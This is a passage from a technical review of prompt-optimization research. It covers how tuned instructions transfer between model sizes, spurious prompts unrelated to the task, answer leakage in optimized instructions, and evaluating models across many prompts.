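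On the three- to five-move puzzles, the models' moves improved by Stockfish's evaluation as well as by how often they matched the published solution. Flash Lite's median regret fell from 1,059 to 568 centipawns and DeepSeek's from 5,723 to 1,935, while Qwen's didn't change. Every puzzle contains a winning tactic, though, and the feedback encouraged the proposer to write advice about finding one. Looking first for checks and captures works well on puzzles, but it helps much less in a quiet opening position with no tactic to find.

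## Giving smaller models instructions tuned on larger ones

A researcher can avoid most of the work of tuning an instruction for each model by tuning one on the strongest model and giving it to all the others. InstructEval did this with Automatic Prompt Engineer but didn't compare the results with instructions tuned on the small models themselves, so it couldn't measure how much performance the small models lost by using a transferred instruction. *PMPO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with five models on a single task.

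### Five models exchange instructions

PMPO (Probabilistic Metric Prompt Optimization) scores each candidate prompt by its *loss*, the negative log probability of the correct answer, so lower is better. Automatic Prompt Engineer had offered log probability as an alternative to accuracy. The model doesn't have to write replies or criticize them during the search, which makes the method practical for small models.

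1. The model marks up to five separable parts of the current instruction. The program hides each part in turn and measures the change in loss. If the loss rises, the part was helping.
2. The program picks the three training examples with the highest loss.
3. For each of these, the model writes four new versions of the instruction, using the example and the results of step 1.
4. The best version replaces the current instruction if its loss is lower.

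The search runs for up to 20 rounds on at most 50 examples. The same model acts as proposer and target.

For the transfer test, Zhao and colleagues used Navigate, a task from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The model reads a list of steps and turns, then says whether someone who follows them ends up back at the start. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and bold marks each model's result under its own instruction.

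| Model tested | Qwen 0.5B's instruction | DeepSeek 1.5B's | Llama 8B's | Qwen 14B's | Qwen 32B's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | **58.0** | 56.8 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 61.2 | **77.2** | 70.0 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8 | 79.2 | **80.0** | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 94.8 | 89.6 | **96.0** | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 97.2 | **98.0** |

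Zhao and colleagues conclude that instructions tuned on large models often work less well on smaller ones, which may struggle with long or complex text. They also conclude that instructions "consistently perform best on the originating model".

The second conclusion is too strong. Three of the five models did best with their own instruction, but for the two largest the lead was only one or two questions out of 250. The 0.5B model tied. Llama did worse with its own instruction than with either of the two from larger models.

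The conclusion about small models depends almost entirely on DeepSeek, whose accuracy fell by 18.8 points (47 questions) when it switched from its own instruction to the 32B model's. The standard error of that difference is at most about 4 points, so the choice of questions can't explain the drop. Llama gained 6 points (15 questions) from the same switch, which could be luck but isn't evidence of harm. The 0.5B model stayed close to chance whichever instruction it was given.

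Using the 32B model's instruction for every model would therefore distort the comparison between sizes, exaggerating some gaps and understating others. The 32B model leads DeepSeek by 20.8 points when each has its own instruction and by 39.6 when both use the 32B model's. With the same change, its lead over Llama shrinks from 18 points to 12.

### What one yes-or-no task can show

The Navigate result shows that a tuned instruction can badly hurt a smaller model's performance, but not how often this happens or whether size is the reason. The DeepSeek model is also the only one of the five that its developers trained on another model's written reasoning. Each instruction came from a single search.

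Zhao and colleagues also gave the large models a much longer request for a rewrite than they gave the small models, and it suggested adding structure, rules and detail. If the large models' instructions were too elaborate for DeepSeek, that request may be part of the reason.

Some of the test questions had probably been used for tuning. The main text describes testing on the examples left over from training, but the appendix describes testing on the full set. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/250, and Navigate has 250 questions, so the full set seems more likely. The overlap would favour each model's own instruction. If tuning raised accuracy by 10 points on the 50 training questions, the reported score would rise by 2 points, enough to produce the leads of the two largest models but not DeepSeek's.

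Low scores on yes-or-no questions are also hard to interpret, because a model could get them by always giving the same answer. It would score 58.0% if that answer were right for 145 of the 250 questions. The 0.5B model scored exactly 58.0% with two different instructions, and DeepSeek scored 58.4%, which is one more correct answer. The paper doesn't report how many of the correct answers are "yes", so this explanation is only a possibility, but counting each model's "yes" and "no" replies would show whether it is right.

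### Eleven models on harder questions

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) mainly studied when researchers can use an open model to explain a closed one, but they also ran a larger exchange of prompts between models as a side experiment. They used GEPA to tune a *system prompt*, the standing instruction that comes before a user's text, for each of eleven models: four Qwen models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, four Llama models, two GPT models and a Gemini model. They then ran each model with the prompts tuned for the other ten.

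The test used 400 questions from the hardest round of ANLI, which asks whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Over the 110 pairs, a prompt from another model lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, or between five and six questions. On average, 90.4% of a model's answers were the same as with the untuned baseline prompt, so about 38 answers changed per pair, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

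This result is much milder than DeepSeek's on Navigate, but the two measure different things. Chlenski and colleagues compared each transferred prompt with the baseline prompt, not with the prompt tuned for the receiving model, so the −1.4 points don't measure what a model loses by going without its own tuning. The average also includes prompts that moved from small models to large ones and between models of similar size, which could hide a loss in one direction.

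The way they scored the answers may matter more. The researchers took the label to which the model assigned the highest probability as the next piece of text, rather than having it write a reply. A model therefore could not lose points for adding an explanation to its answer or getting confused while reasoning. If a large model's instruction hurts a small one mainly in these ways, this test would miss most of the damage.

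The 0.5B Qwen model stood out when it received the prompt tuned for Llama 4 Maverick, a far larger model, because only 54.0% of its answers stayed the same. On another set of questions, it gave right and wrong answers fairly similar probabilities, so a small shift in those probabilities could change many of its answers. This is a simpler explanation than a failure to follow the prompt, though that may also have happened.

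The researchers also measured how far a transferred prompt moved a model's answers towards those of the model the prompt came from. The correlation was 0.71 for Qwen-14B but close to zero for both Llama-8B and GPT-4o, so it didn't track model size. The measure is biased upward because both quantities it compares include the receiving model's original score.

### Model drifting

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) coined the term *model drifting* in *PromptBridge* for the problem that a prompt tuned for one model is suboptimal on another. The term covers transfer in any direction, whether from large to small models or between model families.

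Vera Zúñiga traces the idea to earlier work, including a 2022 study of the order in which demonstrations appear in a prompt. There, the rankings of different orders for a 2.7-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter model had a correlation of only 0.05. One fixed order gave 88.7% accuracy on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% on another. These results concern demonstrations, not instructions, but they show that the ranking of prompts for one model size can be almost unrelated to the ranking for another.

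*S2LPP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues), however, found that models of different sizes preferred similar prompts for answering questions and for judging whether one text implies another. It uses a small model to choose prompts for a large one. Perhaps ordinary templates keep their ranking across model sizes, while an instruction repeatedly revised to fix one model's mistakes does not, though neither study tests this.

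Experiments that vary model size within a family also give mixed results. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) had GPT-4o write instructions from three example questions per task, without showing it the answers or selecting instructions by score. They tested these instructions on three sizes of Llama 3.1 against a short task description plus a request to reason.

| Llama 3.1 model | Short description | Its own instruction | GPT-4o's instruction |
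| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 69.9 |
| 70B | 82.1 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| 405B | 85.0 | 88.5 | 89.0 |

With GPT-4o's instructions, the 8B model gained the most points, and its gap to the 405B model narrowed from 23.0 points to 19.1. Chen and colleagues infer that small models rely more on detailed guidance, but this depends on measuring gains in points. The instructions removed a smaller share of the 8B model's errors (21%) than of the 70B model's (30%) or the 405B model's (26%), so the 8B model gained the most points partly because it had the most errors to begin with.

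In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a prompt writer trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the smaller Flash-lite's score from 42.5% to 47.5% and the larger Pro's from 72.5% to 80%, widening the gap between them by 2.5 points. The only task was closing sequences of brackets.

A model's size may not predict how well instructions tuned on another model will work on it. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) took ten system prompts meant to make a model's creative writing more varied, which a search had found using Qwen3-1.7B, and tested them on two larger models. The prompts had a larger effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B than on the original model and a smaller one on Qwen3-32B. The two larger models have nearly the same number of parameters, but Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only a small part of its network for each token.

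The worst case is from grammar correction. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 50.74 before tuning and 52.28 with its own tuned prompt, but 23.64 with the prompt tuned for Google's Gemini. The score, F0.5, combines the share of the model's corrections that are right, which counts more, with the share of errors it finds. With Gemini's prompt, Qwen found far fewer of the errors. The same prompt slightly raised a Claude model's score, from 57.56 to 58.36. Part of Qwen's drop may come from a difference in batch size, because its own prompt ran on batches of 5 sentences and the standard batch in the comparison was 15.

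Transfer between large models can also fail. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) moved prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. The gains were usually smaller than on DeepSeek, and a few results were worse than with the starting prompt. In the chess study by Lesort and colleagues, about a third of the transfers also lowered the score. A lower score after transfer is therefore not by itself a sign that the receiving model is too small.

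### How an instruction can widen the gap

A simple model shows what a hard instruction does to a comparison. Let *f* be the share of questions on which a model manages to follow the instruction, *a* its accuracy on those questions, and *g* its accuracy on the rest. Its score is

score = f × a + (1 − f) × g

Suppose a small model answers 70% of questions correctly when it follows the instruction, and a large one answers 90% correctly. The small model follows the instruction on 80% of questions and the large one on 98%. If every failure to follow it produces a wrong answer (g = 0), they score 56.0% and 88.2%, and the gap between them grows from 20 points to 32. On a yes-or-no task, where a confused model may still guess right half the time (g = 50%), they score 66.0% and 89.2%, and the gap is 23 points. The same difficulty in following instructions therefore lowers scores less on a task like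 Navigate than on one with open answers.

Zhao and colleagues blame the instructions' length and complexity. The instruction that the 14B model wrote for Navigate has five numbered parts. It sets a starting position, separates movements from turns, requires an update after every command and a check of the final position, and then asks for a chain of thought, a yes or no, and a detailed explanation. A small model could fail to keep track of these steps, while a large one benefits from them.

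Chen and colleagues found that instructions from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, improved most models but hurt Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They suggest the same reason, that the instructions' many steps may have been too complex for Flash Lite. But complexity can't be the whole explanation, because the same instructions raised the scores of Mistral Small 2 and Mistral Small 3 by more than 8 points each, and both had started with lower scores than Flash Lite.

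A large model's instruction might also leave out something a small one needs. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, cut demonstrations to the minimum that kept a model's output the same. They could remove about 86% of the characters for Llama-3.3-70B but only 52% for Llama-3.1-8B. Size alone didn't determine the amount, since the figure was 68% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. An optimizer that rewards short prompts could still remove text that only the smaller models use.

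Instructions about output format cause a separate problem. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* moved prompts between several model families on a large labelling task and found that statements about what to do transferred reliably, while rules about the output's structure had to be changed for each model. If a large model always produces valid JSON and a small one does so 85% of the time, requiring JSON lowers the small model's score by 15% through formatting errors alone.

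Tuned instructions can also address mistakes that the smaller model doesn't make. Optimizers such as GEPA write advice in response to one model's errors, and Chlenski and colleagues found that such advice doesn't generally fix another model's errors. The grammar result may be an example. If Gemini tended to change too much, its tuned prompt would call for fewer changes, and a smaller model that already made few might then correct almost nothing. This is a guess, but it would explain why Qwen missed so many errors.

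Developmental psychologists use the term *auxiliary task demands* for whatever a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. A child may understand a story and still fail a question about it because the question is hard to parse. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank applied the idea to language models in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (2024). They tested the same abilities in more and less demanding ways, for example by asking a model to produce an answer or only to choose between given ones. The more demanding versions lowered scores, and the drop was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. On this view, a long tuned instruction is another such demand, so the measured gap between larger and smaller models includes the difference in how well they handle the instruction.

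### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

We can't tell from the score alone whether DeepSeek failed to do Navigate or failed to follow the instruction. Suppose it keeps its 77.2% accuracy whenever it follows the 32B model's text. To score 58.4% overall, it would have to fail to follow the text on 69% of questions if it guessed in those cases, but on only 24% if it gave no usable answer. Its replies would look very different in these two scenarios. The scorer that Zhao and colleagues used accepts variations in format, so a formatting slip is a less likely cause, but a reply that never reached a yes or no would still count as wrong.

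Reading a sample of replies is the cheapest check. The next is to run both models again with a short, plain instruction and compare the gaps:

extra gap = (large − small, tuned instruction) − (large − small, plain instruction)

If the small model does well with the plain instruction and badly with the tuned one, it can do the task, and the tuned instruction is hurting its performance. Both models need to be tested with both instructions, because the tuned instruction may widen the gap between them by helping the large model without hurting the small one. Zhao and colleagues started every search from "Let's think step by step", which would have worked as the plain instruction. They didn't include it in the transfer table, so we can't tell whether DeepSeek did worse with the 32B model's instruction than it would have with the untuned one.

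A researcher can score a model by its answer probabilities, so that it doesn't have to write its reply in a particular form. The researcher compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word and counts the model as correct if the right one is higher. On Navigate, however, doing this straight after the question would leave the model no chance to reason. Qwen2.5-14B scored 66.0% when told to give only the answer and 90.8% when told to think step by step, so a low score from immediate probabilities could just be due to the missing reasoning. It is better to let the model reason first and then read the probabilities, much as Karmakar and Chatterjee recovered answer letters from finished reasoning.

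Even this doesn't remove every demand on the model. Chlenski and colleagues plotted the difference between the log probabilities of "true" and "false" for Qwen models on 100 questions about short passages. In the instruction-tuned versions, the gap between questions whose answer was true and those whose answer was false widened as the models grew. In the base versions, the difference stayed near zero for both kinds of question at every size, up to 32 billion parameters. A base model that large can presumably understand many of the passages, but it may not have treated the questions, which came in a chat format with a system prompt, as requests to answer "true" or "false".

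If a model fails with the plain instruction, with the tuned one, and when the researcher reads its probabilities after it has reasoned, the most likely explanation is that it can't do the task. The 0.5B Qwen model has been only partly tested in this way on Navigate. It scored between 46% and 58% with five instructions, including one tuned on that model, but all five came from the same optimizer, and nobody reported its probabilities.

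## Irrelevant instructions that change scores

The instruction that hurt DeepSeek on Navigate was about navigation, but a search that selects instructions by score can also pick ones unrelated to the task. Automatic Prompt Engineer's "No comment" instructions, for example, scored highest on truthfulness by letting the model decline to answer. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts with no connection to the task and found some that score as well as ordinary ones, or better.

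A strong proposer can also cause the opposite problem by writing so much about the task that it does part of the small model's work.

### Searching for unrelated prompts

Qwen3.5-27B wrote all the prompts in the main experiments. For each benchmark, the researchers told it to avoid the subject completely and rely on mood, ritual or an invented persona instead. A prompt for school mathematics couldn't contain words like "equation" or "calculate", and a prompt for medical questions couldn't mention patients or treatment. A program rejected any prompt that contained a forbidden word.

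Each prompt still had to include some real instructions to answer the user's question directly and end with a line in a fixed format. The request for mathematics prompts also encouraged hidden ways of shaping the reply, such as "no branching into alternatives" and "steady narrowing of attention".

The search began with 24 prompts. The program scored them on part of the training questions, kept the best five and had Qwen write 24 variations. It did this for three rounds, each time with new questions and a few from earlier rounds. It then scored the top prompts on a validation set and chose the most accurate as the final prompt. The reported scores come from separate test questions, so the selection doesn't inflate them.

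One winning instruction, for OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K, begins "Follow the Directive of the Dim Lantern" and calls for a low and steady voice, "offering no branching trails or scenic detours". Another, for Qwen3.5-27B on GSM8K, describes the model as "the archivist who feeds the inquiry into the brazier", forbids any description of the smoke, and includes the line "Keep your words minimal and heavy."

### How far accuracy moved

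Batorski and colleagues tested four models on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge and murder mysteries. They compared the unrelated prompts with seven general-purpose ones, such as requests to think step by step or plan first, and with PromptWizard, an optimizer that writes prompts about the task. The table shows average percentage accuracy across the benchmarks.

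| Target model | Best general-purpose prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt for each benchmark | One unrelated prompt for all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

The unrelated prompts scored highest only on the largest model, beating PromptWizard by about 5 points and the best general-purpose prompt by 13. On the other three models, they were within about a point of the best method. Judging by the scores, three of the benchmarks had test sets of only about 100, 90 and 50 questions, so small differences there mean little. But the unrelated prompts' lead on the largest model is unlikely to be luck, because it also appears on GSM8K, MedQA and MMLU-Pro, which have far more test questions.

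The limit on reply length may explain this. The researchers cut every reply off at 256 tokens, and several of the general-purpose prompts require preliminary steps that use up this space. Qwen3.5-27B solved 54% of the GSM8K problems with a prompt that told it to consider the general principle first, and 92% with its unrelated prompt. Many of its replies with the first prompt probably ended before they reached an answer, as in Han and Kim's experiment.

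The last column of the table supports this. The prompt that worked for Qwen3.5-27B on all seven benchmarks describes "a strict output filter that removes all conversational elements, context, and justification". It simply asks for only the answer, and it did as well as the seven separate prompts. Batorski and colleagues also tried prompts made mostly of gibberish. On the science questions of GPQA, the two larger models were about as accurate with these as with the readable prompts. The gibberish prompt they print still contains "No extra text" and "One char."

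Brevity can't explain all the results. Some of the winning mathematics prompts ask the model to describe a scene, which should make replies longer. When the researchers tested parts of a murder-mystery prompt separately, the line about answer format scored close to chance, while the full prompt scored highest. They didn't test the obvious baseline, a short, ordinary prompt such as "Answer briefly and end with 'Final answer:'", and they don't report how many replies hit the limit.

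Many of the prompts are also less irrelevant than they look. In one prompt given to Qwen3.5-27B for GPQA, four tiles fall into a tray and only one fits the slot. This is unrelated to science, but it has the structure of a multiple-choice question. Batorski and colleagues compared the prompts' wording with descriptions of the tasks and found them about as dissimilar as random text, but a comparison of overall meaning could easily miss a similarity in structure.

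The questions also show what the task is, so a winning instruction needn't describe it. A GSM8K problem ends by asking for a number, which makes the task clear even if the instruction is about lanterns. With the same instruction and a bare input such as "Egypt", the model would have to guess the task.

Irrelevant text can also lower a score by making a model get the answer format wrong. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The model's accuracy fell from 76% to 10% when the instruction included a few facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins. Most of its replies ended with the placeholder from the format rule instead of a number.

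### Smaller proposers and other models

Larger proposers found better unrelated prompts on average. On the harder mathematics problems of MATH500, prompts from the 27B, 9B and 4B versions of Qwen3.5 averaged 32.5%, 29.6% and 26.3% across the four target models. On GSM8K, the 27B proposer's prompts averaged 68.4% and the 4B proposer's 60.3%.

On MedQA, the averages were 54.4%, 52.9% and 52.2%, but almost all of this difference came from one target, Qwen3.5-27B itself. The 27B and 9B proposers' prompts did equally well for the other three targets. The large model may therefore have been better at writing prompts for itself than for small models, at least on medical questions.

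To test whether prompts transfer between models, Batorski and colleagues gave the two smallest models the prompts found for OLMo-3-7B. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.8% with OLMo's prompt and 53.2% with its own. In the other five comparisons, across GSM8K, MATH500 and MedQA, the models also scored higher with their own prompts, but by only 1 to 5 points.

Transfer between benchmarks looks much worse. With the prompt found for MedQA, OLMo solved only 14.2% of the GSM8K problems, and Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 0.1%. This is partly due to answer format, since MedQA is multiple-choice and its prompt probably asked for a letter, whereas GSM8K needs a number. Transfer was good between the two mathematics benchmarks. OLMo's GSM8K prompt scored 37.6% on MATH500, compared with 38.7% for the prompt found on MATH500 itself.

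### Instructions that contain part of the answer

A proposer that has seen solved examples can include a rule of thumb, a full method, or the answers in the instruction it writes. The score then measures the small model together with whatever the instruction supplies.

Some researchers deliberately put a stronger model's knowledge into the instructions for a smaller one. *K2P* (2026) presents writing an instruction for a fixed "student" model as a way to transfer a teacher's knowledge, much as others train small models on the outputs of large ones. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025), a teacher writes down what the students don't know and the mistakes they make, because the students fail the problems and can't write the guidance themselves. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but the teacher's help contaminates a test of what the small model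 can do.

Agrawal and colleagues published a clear example, an instruction that GEPA wrote for the last step of a system that uses GPT-4.1 Mini to answer HotpotQA questions. The original instruction was one line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version has more than 500 words. It tells the model to give a nickname by itself, to distinguish "English" from "British", and to leave out the nationality when a question asks for a type of company. It also includes, near the end, three questions with their correct answers, one of which is a racing driver's nickname, "the thrill from West Hill".

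The system's test score rose from 38 to 69 after three of its four instructions were rewritten. Three copied answers can't explain a gain of 31 points, especially if they came from training questions. The rules about how to phrase an answer probably account for much more of it. Writing those rules didn't require a stronger model either, because GPT-4.1 Mini appears to have proposed its own instructions. In the same study, instructions that the weaker Qwen3-8B had developed for itself raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six benchmarks by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for instructions developed on GPT-4.1 Mini. So an instruction can contain a lot of useful information from the labelled examples even if no stronger model helped write it.

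Methods in a prompt are harder to classify than copied answers. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) used GEPA to develop prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompts roughly doubled in length as they moved from stating what to do towards explaining how to do it. Those for algebra proofs came to recommend Eisenstein's criterion, a test that can show that a polynomial doesn't factor. One prompt gives a specific bound for 1/√k, which is useful for certain sums and hardly anything else.

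A hint like this can distort a comparison between model sizes because it mainly helps a model that wouldn't have used the idea unprompted. If the large model already uses Eisenstein's criterion without the hint and the small one doesn't, adding it to the shared instruction narrows the gap in scores, even though the small model itself hasn't changed. But hints don't always help. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), adding mathematical rules of thumb raised accuracy on the training problems from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy was 50.2%, slightly below the original prompt's 51.1%.

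### Checking what an instruction contains

The easiest check is to read the highest-scoring instructions. A reader would immediately notice the dim lantern and the racing driver's nickname. When there are many prompts, a model can read them instead. In *AgentGrad* (2026), an audit of 48 final prompts found material from particular examples in three of them. Researchers can also try to prevent the problem. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* lets its optimizer use the examples to diagnose errors but forbids using them as illustrations in the prompt.

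Reading the instructions is less reliable for rules that look general. The advice about "English" and "British" could be a sensible convention or something left over from one training question. A reader also can't tell which sentence raised the score. Sorting the text into format rules, advice and examples, as Lesort and colleagues did for chess, shows what it contains, but the researcher has to delete each part and run the model again to see how that part affects the score.

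Comparing the small model's scores with the optimized prompt and with a plain description of the task shows how much the optimized text adds. *GFlowPO* (2026) prints such descriptions beside its optimized prompts, which spell out decision rules that the plain versions leave implicit. The difference in score still reflects both knowledge and format. In the study by Giummarra and colleagues, part of GEPA's gain on MATH-500 came from telling the model to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular form, which turned near misses into correct answers. The plain description should therefore include the same format rules, so that only the advice differs.

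The baseline prompt also has to be plain. Pandey and colleagues compared their optimized prompts with two handwritten ones, but even the simpler one lists proof techniques to try. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the more detailed handwritten prompt beat the optimized one on both benchmarks. The margin was only one problem on each if the tests had 36 problems, as the scores suggest.

A program can search the instruction for copied answers. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, needed such a check because their prompt writer sees the reference answer to every question. They break the prompt, the question and the answer into short runs of characters and calculate

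overlap = (runs from the answer that are in the prompt but not in the question) / (runs from the answer that are not in the question)

and reject a prompt if the overlap is too high. As they acknowledge, the measure stays low when the prompt rephrases the answer or gives only its conclusion. If a worked solution contains 300 such runs and the prompt reveals only the final "42", the overlap is likely to be below 1%. They therefore also reject phrases such as "The final answer is 42." For questions answered with "yes" or a letter, a search like this is nearly useless, because those strings turn up everywhere.

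The researcher also has to search the instructions for test answers, because a proposer that saw only training examples may still know the test questions from its own training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base five solved examples and one test question in abstract algebra. The model answered, then wrote out the next test questions in order, with the options and correct answers. This doesn't show that proposers put memorized questions into instructions, but if they did, a search for the training examples alone would miss them.

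The remaining check is to try the instruction on a related task, as Lesort and colleagues did when they moved from chess puzzles to chess play. Copied answers shouldn't help there, but a general method will, so an instruction full of the proposer's algebra could still pass. An instruction that doesn't mention the task could also pass, since OLMo's lantern prompt worked nearly as well on MATH500 as the prompt found there. A good instruction can fail if the new task needs a different kind of answer, so the related task should at least use the same answer format.

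## Scoring every model on the same set of instructions

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) measured how much the choice of instruction affects a ranking, something that checking an instruction's contents doesn't show. It studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare texts by meaning, and many of which take a short instruction along with the text. The main public leaderboard, MTEB, scores each model with one prompt per task, and the model's developer can supply that prompt.

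### How far unequal instructions can move a ranking

The study tests six open models, each with at most 0.6 billion parameters, on eleven data sets for searching, classifying, clustering and comparing texts. Three language models each wrote 15 prompts for every data set, and about 40 per data set remained after near-duplicates were removed. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then ranked the six models by how many of the others each one beat on each data set. The table shows each model's average rank over 1,000 resamplings of the data sets and prompts, where 1 is best.

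| Model | All with reported prompts | Own best prompts, others' reported | Own best prompts, others' worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| bge-large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| bge-base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| bge-small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Any of the six models can reach first place if it gets its best prompts and the others get their worst. This requires one party to control every model's prompts, as a company does when it publishes its own comparison table. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present this result as an upper limit on manipulation, not as a description of the leaderboard.

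A developer who can only choose prompts for its own model has much less influence on the ranking. The two weakest models gain about one place each, and the top three places don't change. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen write that bge-large rises from fifth to third, overtaking multilingual-e5-large, but bge-large stays near fourth in the resampled ranks. They also chose the best and worst prompts by test score, which somewhat exaggerates both extremes (the winner's curse).

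The three BGE models show why the worst case is so extreme. Their reported prompt for every task is "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:". For judging tweet sentiment, it was the worst prompt for bge-base, which scored 0.417 with it and 0.518 with "Label this example:". For finding arguments on controversial questions, it was the best prompt for bge-small, which scored 0.576 with it and 0.009 with a generated prompt that named the task and the data set. No developer would keep such a poor prompt, but a rival could include it in a comparison table.

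Most models' reported scores were above their median scores across the generated prompts. Developers may have deliberately chosen prompts that raised the scores, or they may just have reported results from the prompt that worked best during development.

### Average, maximum and distribution

The alternative is to fix a set of instructions before seeing any scores, run every model on all of them, and report how the scores are distributed. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this. It reports the evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks that Sadrieh reviews. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the benchmark's own instruction, and a person removed the incorrect paraphrases. This left about 175 to 240 instructions per task, and the researchers ran each one on 100 examples. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of eleven with one instruction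 and ninth with another.

Mizrahi and colleagues propose four measures. Let s(i) be a model's score, between 0 and 1, under instruction i.

- average = the mean of s(i) over all the instructions
- maximum = the highest s(i)
- saturation = 1 − (maximum − average)
- combined score = saturation × maximum

They recommend the maximum for a developer building one application around one fixed instruction. They also recommend checking that score on new examples, because the highest of several scores tends to be inflated by chance (the winner's curse). The average suits model developers who want to show how well their model handles different wordings. The combined score is for choosing a model to run many different applications.

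These measures can differ sharply. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place with a maximum of 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's saturation is 1 − (0.74 − 0.17) = 0.43, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. A model that scored 0.50 with every instruction would have a combined score of 0.50 and rank well ahead of Falcon.

An average and a maximum still leave out most of the distribution of scores. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting quantiles. It treats the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the low end for a user who knows nothing about prompting. The paper's method, PromptEval, estimates these quantiles without running every instruction on every question.

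1. Run the model on a small sample of instruction–question pairs, spread evenly over the instructions and the questions.
2. Fit a statistical model in which each instruction i has a strength θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).
3. Use the fitted model to fill in the pairs that weren't run.
4. Calculate each instruction's score and the quantiles over all the instructions.

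This simplest version is crude because it treats a good instruction as making every question easier by the same amount. More elaborate versions also use features of the instruction's text. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, PromptEval estimated performance quantiles across 100 prompt templates with about as many runs as it takes to test two templates on every question. Estimating the extreme quantiles takes more runs than estimating the median.

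The same experiments suggest that scoring every model on the same set of instructions matters less for a broad benchmark than for a narrow one. Averaged over MMLU's 57 subjects, scores changed relatively little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first of 15 models with every template. Within a single subject, most models scored about 10 points higher with their best template than with their worst.

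Faghih and colleagues later recommended reporting three accuracies for paraphrased questions. The first counts a question only if the model answers correctly under every wording, the second is the expected accuracy over wordings, and the third counts a question if the model answers correctly under at least one wording. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses several rewordings of the prompt when a judge compares two models' answers. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the novelty of models' outputs, repeats its main experiment with five handwritten alternatives to the original prompt. It checks separately whether the models' ranking stays the same across wordings and whether their scores stay similar. One model scored 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the others.

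### What to average over

A researcher who fixes a set of prompts still has to decide which differences between them to average over. If the published result names a setting, as "two-shot accuracy" names the number of examples, *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) recommends reporting each value of that setting separately. It recommends averaging over a setting if the result doesn't name it and any version could stand in for any other. Wording and option order belong in the average because results don't usually name them. If the researcher is unsure, the paper advises reporting separately.

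The researchers tested 15 open models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters on the multiple-choice questions of ARC-Easy, and 11 of these models on three other benchmarks. Each benchmark had 2,365 questions. They combined four wordings of the instruction with four orders of the answer options to make 16 configurations, and ran each configuration both zero-shot and with two solved examples before each question.

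On ARC-Easy, Qwen2-1.5B trails Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points zero-shot and leads by 16.6 points with two examples. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen a 6.4-point lead, which matches neither result. Across the four benchmarks, the ranking reversed in this way for 16 of the 270 pairs of models, and averaging still produced a single winner for 15 of them.

### Intervals for every pair at once

Li and Ni count a reversal only if both gaps are too large to be due to the choice of questions. The number of comparisons makes this harder to judge. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, which gives 210 gaps across the two settings. Even if all the models were equally good, ordinary 95% intervals would wrongly exclude zero for about ten of them.

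Their intervals cover all 210 gaps at once. For each question, let d be model A's accuracy minus model B's, averaged over the 16 configurations. The interval for the gap is

mean of d ± q × (standard deviation of d) / √2,365

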